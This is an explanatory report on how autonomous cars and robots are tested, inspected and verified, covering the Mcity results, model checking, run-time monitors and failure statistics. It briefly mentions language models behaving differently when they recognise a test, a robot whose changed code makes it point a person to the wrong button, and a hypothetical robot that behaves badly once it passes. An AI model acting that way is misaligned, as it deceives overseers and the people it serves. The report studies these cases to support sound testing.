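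A computer can also search for failures. It runs a case in simulation, scores how close the machine came to hurting someone, then changes the values in the case and tries again, focusing on changes that brought the machine closer to causing harm. *SafePlanner* found the hazardous behaviours in Baidu's software using this general kind of search.

Tom Huck, Christoph Ledermann and Torsten Kröger applied the idea to factory robots in 2021. Their program searched for dangerous things a worker might do, since a robot that is safe when everyone follows the procedure may be unsafe when someone skips a step or reaches across at the wrong moment. There are too many possible sequences of actions to try them all, so the program ruled out those that the job made impossible, gave priority to small departures from the normal routine, and used a measure of risk to guide the search. They demonstrated it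 on a simulated workplace with a worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot.

Preferring small departures is sensible because an unrestricted search will soon find extreme behavior, such as a worker climbing onto the conveyor belt. Someone still has to judge whether each result is foreseeable, and whether it exposes a fault in the robot or only in the simulator.

### Simulator, track and street

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. The Michigan team ran 783 cases three times each, for a total of 2,349 runs. At ten minutes each to set up and drive, those runs would take about 390 hours on a track. A simulator can also repeat a case exactly after a software update, and nobody gets hurt. These advantages probably explain why, among the robot-testing papers that Chur and colleagues reviewed, 43 dealt with simulation and only 13 with real-world tests.

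A simulator leaves out details such as how a wet road reflects headlights or how a tyre grips loose gravel. In replayed recordings, the other road users also don't react to the car under test. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded lorry behind will drive straight through it. Simulated traffic that responds to the car avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how well human drivers have been modelled.

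Tests on a closed track use real brakes, tyres and sensors in real weather. Testers use soft dummies on low, motorised platforms that a car can drive over without damage. Each run costs much more, so testers can try only a few cases, and they can't choose the weather. The track is also less cluttered than a real street, so a dummy crossing it is easier to pick out than a person among parked cars, shop windows and other pedestrians.

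In supervised operation among the public, the machine encounters people who weren't told how to behave, in situations that nobody thought to list. But testers can't stage or repeat a near miss with these people, and the supervisor may step in before the machine decides what to do. The European Commission allows road tests only if they pose no risk to other road users, which, taken literally, would rule out driving on any public road.

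Regulators want simulation, track tests and real-world tests because each method misses something that another can catch. The UN rules of June 2026 require credible testing by all three, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The European Commission will not accept simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, with collision avoidance tested on a track and behaviour at junctions tested on the road.

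### Checking a simulator against the track

A manufacturer that relies on a simulator has to show that the simulator's results match physical tests. Engineers run some of the simulated cases on a track, several times each because real runs vary. They then enter each run's measured starting conditions into the simulator and compare the simulated run with the real one, checking when the car began to brake, how its speed fell and how close it came to the dummy.

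Small errors in a simulator matter most in close cases. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the real one manages only 5 on a damp surface. From 20 mph, the simulated car needs 6.7 metres to stop after the brakes take hold, and the real one needs 8. The difference is harmless if the simulated car stops 10 metres short of a pedestrian, but if it stops only 1 metre short, the real car would hit her.

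Engineers should therefore agree on the acceptable error before they see the results, and set a tighter limit for cases near the line between a pass and a collision. They shouldn't rely on the average error, because it would be zero for a simulator that stops the car a metre too early in half the runs and a metre too late in the other half. They also need fresh cases for the comparison, because anyone can adjust a simulator to reproduce runs they already have.

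A close match between simulated and real tests is evidence only for conditions like those compared. A simulator checked in dry daylight may be useless for snow at night. The European Commission wants the assessment to define the limits of a manufacturer's use of its simulator. It also wants records of the data, the training of the people who run the tests, and every version of the simulator that produced results for approval. A proposed June 2026 amendment to the UN rules would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

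The behaviour of simulated people needs to be checked against real data, as does the performance of simulated brakes. The Michigan team's virtual traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's accident records. These rates are very close, but Liu and colleagues had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes so that the mix of crashes would match real statistics. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also had no real measurements of traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

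### The Mcity tests

The Michigan team works at Mcity, the university's test track, which has junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights. The team wants independent testers to put driverless cars through a two-part test, treating them as black boxes.

The Behavioral Competency Test checks 14 basic skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called it the Driver Licensing Test. A car fails a skill if it collides in any run. Testers also grade how cautious the car was, from aggressive to ultra-conservative.

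The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in unscripted simulated traffic for whole trips. The simulated drivers sometimes overlook a vehicle near them, as human drivers do. To save time, the software makes dangerous manoeuvres around the car more frequent than in real life, then corrects for this when it estimates the crash rate.

Liu and colleagues tried both parts on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that researchers use widely. It passed six of the 14 skills.

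| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting over | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right into its path | 72 | 2.8% |
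| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly in its lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |

In the two pedestrian scenarios, the car hit no one in 150 runs on a marked crossing, but hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs away from one. Those collisions included 21 of the 27 low-risk runs, although the car was travelling at the same 5 metres per second. It began braking after 0.6 to 1.5 seconds on the crossing, but often much later elsewhere, and then usually too gently.

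The car gave way to the pedestrian in only six of the 21 runs without a collision. In the other 15, it got past before the pedestrian reached its path. A tester who counted only collisions would credit the car for those 15 runs, even though it avoided a collision because of timing.

Other results also show why testers should record how a car behaves and not just whether it crashes. When an oncoming vehicle drifted over the line, the car never steered aside in any of the 153 runs, so the 44 runs without a collision are not evidence that it can avoid one. The car passed the cut-in test, but it braked at about 2 metres per second squared whether the situation called for very little braking or more than twice that much. In many of the runs it passed, it was excessively cautious. For example, it stopped at least 7.4 metres behind other vehicles and often waited five seconds or more after a pedestrian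 had left its path.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also revealed problems that nobody had written a scenario for. At one roundabout, if another vehicle edged in at a particular position, the car planned a new path and then got stuck. The team reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Elsewhere, the car stopped on a green light and blocked the junction because its software ignored the traffic light when predicting what other vehicles would do, and so expected a vehicle facing a red light to drive through.

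The team then tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track. The car ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla sold for use under a driver's supervision. The two scenarios were a vehicle turning left across the car's path and a child crossing away from a marked crossing. Robotic platforms carried a dummy vehicle and a dummy child. The testers attached a satellite positioning device to the car to time the dummies' movements, but gave the car's software no information. The ten cases, five in each scenario, covered every risk level, and the Tesla passed them all, driving at about 20 mph.

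The Tesla tests show that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help, which was their purpose. Ten passes are far too few to show that the Tesla is safe, and the other 12 skills went untested. It would also be unfair to compare the Tesla's result with Autoware's, because the Tesla drove on a track and Autoware drove in a simulator, at different speeds and in different cases.

For the second part, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove round the empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The car crashed virtually in various ways, much as it had in simulation. In one crash, the car had a green light and another vehicle ran a red. The car slowed but still collided with it.

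Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They bypassed Autoware's object detection and supplied the exact location of every object, so the results don't account for perception errors. Simulating people's driving realistically over long periods remains difficult. The 14 skills may not represent all city driving, and the vehicle collisions and pedestrian crashes they correspond to made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the local county. Only the traffic-light scenario tests obedience to traffic law. The physical tests were meant to show that the method is practical, not to give comprehensive results.

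Another limit is that the method assumes a car which passes one case has no hidden failure in the cases close to it. Its claim that passing every case establishes a skill with 95% confidence depends on this assumption. Autoware's results cast doubt on it. In one case where a vehicle turned right into its path, the car failed to brake in one run and collided, but braked and avoided a collision in two others that started almost identically.

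### Tuning to the test

Once a manufacturer knows the test scenarios, its engineers can improve the car's score without making it much safer. The European Commission's minimum tests use a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h. A manufacturer could adjust its software until the car handled those speeds perfectly, without ever finding out how it responds to someone crossing at 9 km/h. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally work on the cases they keep failing.

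The pedestrian results from Mcity show how misleading a narrow test could be. If testers had put every pedestrian on a marked crossing, Autoware would have had a perfect record with pedestrians.

Varying the test cases makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its car to the test. In Europe the approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, and can add scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed in April 2026 that assessors under the UN rules should be able to identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. The Driving Intelligence Test starts each lap with different traffic, so a manufacturer can't tune its car to a fixed sequence of events, though it could still tune the car to the way the simulated drivers behave.

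Testers can also keep some cases secret until the day of the test. If a car fails one, they should test the repaired car on new cases, since repeating the old one would show only that the engineers had fixed that case. But a manufacturer can't challenge an unfair case it hasn't seen, so publishing each set of cases after use and then replacing it seems a reasonable compromise.

### Dummies that keep walking

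A dummy on a platform follows its programme, whereas a person might notice the car, hesitate, run back for a dropped toy or wave the driver on. In the Mcity cut-in scenario, the other vehicle also keeps a constant speed, whatever the car being tested does. Fixed movements make a test easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what makes people hard to predict.

The adult who steps out 12 metres ahead in the table above is a trivial case if she keeps walking, because she will be gone before the car arrives. But if she sees the car and freezes after 1.3 seconds, she will be near the middle of its path, and a car that has kept going at 5 metres per second will be 5.5 metres away. After another half-second to react, it will have 3 metres left and must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. The case is now high risk, but a tester who followed the Michigan method would have left it out. Cruise's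 robotaxi relied on a similar assumption in San Francisco when it sped up towards a woman who then stopped in the road.

Testers can program a platform to stop or turn back partway, and should do so at several points. For a slow delivery robot, they can use actors, who will react more naturally than any dummy, although they still know that the robot is coming.

### Machines that recognise a test

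The best-known machines that behaved differently under test were Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that could detect an emissions test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. During a test the car kept its emissions controls fully on, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

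The laboratory tests were precise and repeatable, which helped the software recognise them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

A driverless car would have even more clues that it is being tested, such as its location and a street that is empty except for one dummy on a platform. It could also behave differently in a test without any intent to cheat. The European Commission lets manufacturers modify a car for testing, for example by changing its map data, as long as they document the changes and show that these don't affect the results. Large language models can also treat a situation as a likely test and behave differently as a result, which matters for robots they control.

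To check whether a car behaves differently when it is being tested, testers can compare how it drives on the track with how it drives on ordinary journeys. If it leaves 3 metres for dummies but only 1 metre for real pedestrians at the same speed, the manufacturer should explain the difference. Testers can also stage the same scenario at an unfamiliar site without warning. Before either comparison, they should take the car from the working fleet and confirm that it runs the same software as the cars the public will encounter.

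## Inspecting how the machine decides

Volkswagen's cheat was software, so an engineer with access to the code could in principle have found it without driving a car. Inspection can also help testers with situations that nobody has staged, as Arnold and Scheutz argued.

An inspector can go further with some machines and prove something about every possible situation. Suppose a robot chooses badly in one of 10,000 possible situations. A tester who tries 100 of them at random will miss the fault 99% of the time. A proof would cover all 10,000, but only in a model of the robot and its surroundings, so someone has to check that the model matches the real robot and surroundings.

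### A robot that simulates its next move

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a decision procedure that is unusually easy to inspect. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called it a consequence engine. It is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controls and contains a copy of the robot, the people nearby and the hazards around them. It works in five steps:

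1. It reads the current position and heading of the robot and of each person.
2. It simulates one possible next action of the robot, together with what each person would do in the meantime.
3. It scores the predicted danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It does the same for every other possible action.
5. It applies a rule to the scores, and the robot carries out the action that the rule selects.

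Suppose a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground, and only the robot can detect it.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous to her, which here is the collision. An inspector can read and dispute these numbers. For example, if the engine adds up several people's scores, it will collide with two people (8) to save one from falling (10), but not with three (12).

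On the real robot, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves every half second, each 10 seconds into the future. The simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was just long enough to simulate them all.

### Two at risk and one rescuer

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software, and other robots stood in for people. In every run, when one of these robots headed for the hole, the rescuer left its own route and cut across the robot's path, triggering its collision avoidance and turning it away.

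The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. According to Winfield's (2014) blog post of the same title, the rescuer saved one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs, it had enough time to save one, but it started towards one robot, turned to the other and reached neither.

Tests with only one robot at risk would have shown a perfect record, but an inspector could have predicted trouble from the design, because the engine made a new choice every half second and had no rule for sticking to it. Winfield left out a rule for choosing between two robots at risk, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But picking one at random and sticking with it requires very little ethical judgment, and would probably have saved one robot in most of the 14 runs.

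The setting was also much easier than a street. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, the researchers gave the rescuing robot the hole's location, and the simulator ran on a laptop. The rescues relied on the other robot turning away, which a person looking at her phone might not do. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, reported that there were still none in the real world.

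### One changed line

A robot that can predict harm to people won't necessarily prevent it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an experiment with two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, one acting as a helper and the other standing in for a person. The "person" had to choose between two buttons, one with a reward and the other a penalty, and only the helper knew which was which. The helper could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one.

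For each option, the helper predicted how far it and the person would end up from the wrong button. It turned each distance *d* into a score of

1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

which is about 0.08 at the wrong button and close to 1 well away from it. A single line of code then determined which score to maximise.

| What the line maximises | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one |
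| The robot's own score | Went for the reward itself and ignored the person |
| Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the right one |

All three robots had the same ability to predict what a person would do, so an inspector who confirms this ability learns little about how a robot will use it. The inspector has to read the line of code that ranks the outcomes and confirm that the robots on sale still contain it. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot authenticate its rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that misuse should be prevented by law. The server might still be useful because it would detect a robot running the wrong version by mistake.

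### Checking every state

An inspector can read one line of code but can't work out by eye what it will do in every situation. A model checker is a program that does this automatically. Whenever an input could take several values, the checker follows one of them to the end, then goes back and tries the others until it has covered every state that the inspected code can reach. In each state, it checks whether a specified property holds.

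In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could analyse it. They replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares, with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second person. Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker property: if the robot registers that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, it never registers that the person has fallen in.

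This property is less reassuring than it sounds, because the robot can satisfy it despite a failure that its own earlier choice caused. The hole was in the way because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner of the grid. Similarly, a car can pass a braking test even though it approached too fast.

The model also gave very different results from the physical robots. In the model, the robot always saved the first person and saved both about 28% of the time. The physical robot saved at least one person in 58% of its runs and both in 9%. The main reason for the difference was the model's crude grid, which let the robot cross the whole floor in one step and left it no time to waver on the way.

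Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four possible actions and used the model checker to try all 65,536 combinations of four predicted outcomes for each action: a person falling, the robot falling, a person colliding and the robot colliding. The engine selected an action predicted to put a person in the hole only when all the other actions were predicted to do the same.

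This is probably the more useful proof because it doesn't depend on a particular floor plan. But it covers only the machine's choice of action. The machine's predictions could still be wrong, as they were when Waymo's cars set off past stopped school buses.

### From two options to three

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, wrote a robot's ethical rules as explicit logic, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example. Under these laws a robot must protect people, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A tool translated the robot's own rules into the model used for model checking, so the program they checked was closer to the one they ran. Model checking becomes harder as the model grows.

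When the robot had two options, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each law took less than a minute. With three options, the researchers gave up on the check after a week. They then assumed that the robot's comparisons were consistent, so that if A was safer than B and B safer than C, A was safer than C. That let the checker finish, but the model still had 1,708,076 states and each law took about three days to check with only three options, whereas a car's planning software may compare hundreds of paths.

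Assumptions like this can also be false in the real world. Bremner and colleagues describe a way to check them while the robot is working, so it can respond when it enters conditions the proof doesn't cover.

### A small program with a veto

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by verifying a small program that supervises a large one. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) tried this with a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drove the robot, and a separate agent had a single rule, to stop if an obstacle came within 5 centimetres.

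A model checker proved that whenever the agent registers that an obstacle is too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. A second proof used a model of the software that passes commands to the wheels, and showed that after a stop request the modelled software lets through only commands for zero speed.

In a simulated nuclear store, the agent stopped the robot before it reached the safety threshold. The agent had to intervene several times even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from walls. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path while it drove, and it stopped every time.

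The laboratory tests matter because the main proof is weak. The word "eventually" in the proved property sets no deadline. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.3 metres per second. The agent also records the robot as stopped as soon as the agent sends the command, so the property would hold even for a robot with no brakes.

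Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The proofs don't account for sensor errors or delayed messages, and in this prototype the agent and the navigation software used the same laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could make both fail. They also warn that stopping doesn't guarantee safety, since the robot may stop beside a hazard. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but they hope to give the agent harder ones, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

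### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is a mathematical argument that no inspector could have a general method for deciding whether robots behave ethically. It starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

The standard proof, set out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) adapted the argument to robots, which keep reacting to their surroundings instead of calculating an answer and stopping.

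No checker can determine, for every robot, whether it will always behave ethically. For any program X, we could build a robot that behaves ethically while running X in the background, but drives at the nearest person if X finishes. This robot always behaves ethically if and only if X never finishes. A perfect ethics checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

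Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove a similar result about testing. A robot that can read the tester's verdict could behave badly if it passes and well forever if it fails, so either verdict would be wrong.

The theorem rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A regulator doesn't need one, because it only has to judge the particular program that a manufacturer submits, and it can refuse any program it can't verify. It will sometimes reject a safe machine, but the manufacturer can then write a program that is easier to check.

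The theorem does not apply to bounded models because its proof requires unlimited memory, either in the robot or in a remote computer that it consults. If a program has a finite number of states, a model checker can in principle examine them all. Every real robot has finite memory, so the practical obstacle is the number of states. One gigabyte can hold more than 2 to the power of 8 billion different patterns, and Bremner and colleagues had difficulty with even a third option.

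Another option is to restrict the system's design. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide the question for arbitrary AI systems but point out that engineers can build systems from operations they have already proved sound. They also want every system to halt after a finite number of steps, though a drone would need to land first. A time limit on each decision wouldn't be enough, because the robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof already make each decision promptly but go on making decisions for ever.

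Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether a machine's traits are decidable, but Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think their result rules out ethical governors like Arkin's. That seems to go too far, because a governor only has to recognise a dangerous action before the robot carries it out and have a safer alternative. It doesn't have to foresee everything a program will ever do.

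### Monitors that check as the machine runs

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a machine's behaviour against a rule while the machine is working. It can raise an alarm or, like the agent on the nuclear robot, take control. For example, a monitor could enforce the single rule that a car must not move off while a school bus has its stop arm out. That monitor would have kept Waymo's cars stopped, whatever their software predicted about being in the way.

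*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes monitors in two other settings. In a simulated warehouse, one checked the distance between a worker and a robot hanging from the ceiling. In another project, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, and their monitors detected faults they had deliberately introduced. Trials on physical hardware also exposed problems with requirements that the robot had seemed to meet in simulation.

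Monitors rely on sensors too, so the one for school buses would fail if the camera missed the stop arm. A monitor also has to act while a safe action is still possible. Waiting until a pedestrian is 2 metres from a car travelling at 30 mph is far too late.

### Why learned controllers are harder to inspect

All of these proofs depend on rules that someone wrote down, but a learned controller is usually a neural network, in which layers of simple units turn sensor readings into commands using numbers set by training. An inspector can read every number and still not know what the machine will do. If each unit is either on or off, a network with only 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

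During training, engineers often penalise a network for unstable behaviour at sampled states. These penalties typically don't guarantee stability in states far from the samples (Davydov, 2025, *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*).

Verification tools avoid checking each pattern separately by taking a range of inputs and calculating a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If every output in that range is safe, the proof is complete. However, the calculated range is often much too wide. Suppose a car is anywhere from 0 to 1 metre left of its line, and the controller always steers it back by exactly that distance. The car always ends up on the line, but a tool that treats the drift and the correction as separate ranges will calculate that the car could be up to a metre off on either side. This error can grow with each further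 step.

Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter answers but takes more computation. Ten sensor readings with ten ranges each make 10 billion combinations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tracks how quantities depend on each other from one step to the next, and splits the ranges selectively. Its method proves that a system will reach its goal and avoid unsafe states over a fixed number of steps, from every starting point in a given set. The method does significantly better than earlier tools, but according to the paper, even the best existing tools can't yet handle the networks and physics of real autonomous machines.

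Other researchers train the controller to be easy to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes training a network together with a mathematical certificate that the machine's possible paths draw closer together over time, so it recovers after a knock. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, covers similar ways to train networks with certificates.

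These guarantees cover control, such as keeping a vehicle stable or out of a region with known coordinates. They don't establish that a camera system will recognise every pedestrian. Proving that would first require defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which nobody knows how to do.

### Filters for generalist robots

The models that drive generalist robots are far larger, and they sometimes make basic mistakes, such as carrying a drink over a power strip. Researchers have therefore tried correcting the model's commands without changing the model itself. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a common tool for this, the control barrier function, as fast and minimally invasive.

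Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person. A simple barrier function is the distance between them minus 0.5. The filter limits how fast this number may fall, for example to a rate per second equal to its current value. The robot and the person may then approach each other at up to 1 metre per second when they are 1.5 metres apart, at up to 0.2 metres per second when they are 0.7 metres apart, and not at all at half a metre. If the model's command is within the limit, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that brings the command within the limit. A person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the limit at 1.5 metres, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, the filter can no longer guarantee the half-metre distance.

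*VLPSA* (2026) applies a filter of this kind to a robot arm among moving obstacles, without retraining the learned model. It sets out conditions under which neither the arm nor the object it is holding will hit anything. This guarantee covers only collisions, so the arm could still hand a toddler a blueberry they might choke on or bring someone a second dose of sleeping tablets.

Filters are hard to extend to such hazards because changing what counts as unsafe usually means redesigning or retraining them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether a single learned filter could take its safety rules in ordinary language instead. A household could then tell its robot to keep drinks away from the laptop. But because the filter is learned, an inspector would have to check whether it applied the rule as intended.

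## How much evidence a pass requires

When nobody can prove that a machine is safe, testers have to run it and count its failures. If it never fails, it may be very safe, or there may have been too few tests to reveal a problem. A fairly simple calculation shows how much evidence of safety a clean record provides, which is discouragingly little for events as rare as deaths.

### What a clean record proves

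Suppose a machine fails in a proportion *p* of situations. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

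For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The Tesla that passed all ten of its cases at Mcity could still fail about a quarter of similar cases. The best-protected robot arms in the RoboRisk trials caused no harm in 13 physical tasks, but their true rate of harm could be as high as 21%.

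The rule assumes that the machine stays the same during testing, that testers notice every failure, and that the trials are independent. Repeated runs of one case in a simulator are not independent, so 1,000 of them provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than 1,000.

Most importantly, the rule assumes that the trials are representative of the conditions the machine will face in use. Suppose a delivery robot crosses quiet junctions 1,000 times without failing. The 0.3% upper limit on its failure rate applies only to those junctions. If a tenth of its real crossings are at busy junctions, where it fails 5% of the time, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%.

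Requiring zero failures also rejects many good machines. To show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A machine that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of passing. If the tester instead runs about 4,700 trials and allows one failure, the protection against bad machines is the same and the good machine's chance of passing rises to 31%.

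### One death in ten million hours

The European Commission suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for driverless vehicles entering the market. This figure appears in a footnote to the 2022 regulation, which cites accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The limit is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The 2026 amendment did not change the footnote.

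A manufacturer relying on driving alone would need about 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death to show that a vehicle meets this limit. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometres. The European Commission notes in the amendment that, except for automated parking, EU rules let a manufacturer register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. A fleet of that size, working 16 hours a day, would take almost three and a half years to drive 30 million hours. If one person died in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours, regardless of who was to blame.

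*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to American roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that humans drove. It finds that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

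Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Over 9 billion miles, human drivers at that rate would kill about 100 people, and cars that were 20% safer would kill about 80. Chance alone can easily move such totals by ten in either direction, so even 9 billion miles would barely be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars. Waymo's fleet had covered nearly 275 million driverless miles by June 2026, but it was carrying the public and used many versions of its software.

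These calculations leave out everything engineers know about a car before road testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, suggests asking how much driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a car is either sound, with one death per 100 million hours of driving, or flawed, with one per million. If inspection and testing have made engineers 90% sure that it is sound, a million hours without a death raises that to 96%. If they start at 50%, the same million hours raises it only to 73%.

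This is more realistic, since a sensible company knows something about a car before putting it on the road. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure, and a manufacturer has an interest in making that figure high. An assessor should ask what evidence supports it, and how much driving the claim would need if the manufacturer had been less confident.

### Counting something more common

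Testers need much less driving if they count accidents instead of deaths. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* gives 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the rate for an average German driver. Showing that a car does better takes about 300,000 accident-free hours, which the fleet of 1,500 could drive in under two weeks.

Fewer injury crashes are evidence of fewer deaths only if the machine's crashes are about as deadly as people's. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes involving human drivers in four American urban areas and found about 68 with non-fatal injuries for each fatal one. A driverless car could have 80% fewer non-fatal injury crashes and still kill as many people, if it had one fatal crash for every 14 non-fatal ones. That might happen if its quick reactions prevented most minor crashes in town but it didn't recognise an overturned lorry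 on a fast road.

Near misses are even more common. Testers can count hard braking, or moments when the time to collision falls below a second. But a car that doesn't detect a cyclist won't brake, so a count of hard braking would miss the most dangerous fault. Another car might pass close to people because it measures distances well, and so look less safe than it is. Testers should therefore use cars that have already had crashes to check that their measure goes up when crashes do.

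### Making danger common in a simulator

The Driving Intelligence Test at Mcity makes dangerous manoeuvres artificially common, then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this. For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000. Testers simulate 500 trips with a dangerous cut-in and 500 without. The car being tested crashes in ten of the dangerous trips, or 2%, and in none of the ordinary ones. Since one real trip in 10,000 is dangerous, the estimated crash rate is 2% of 1/10,000, or two crashes per million trips. The testers would need about five million trips to see ten crashes if cut-ins occurred at their natural rate.

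By the rule for clean records, however, 500 ordinary trips without a crash cannot rule out a crash rate as high as 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. The method saves so much work because testers assume they know where the danger is, and that assumption can be badly wrong. At Mcity, Autoware hit the pedestrian in most of the *low-risk* runs away from a crossing.

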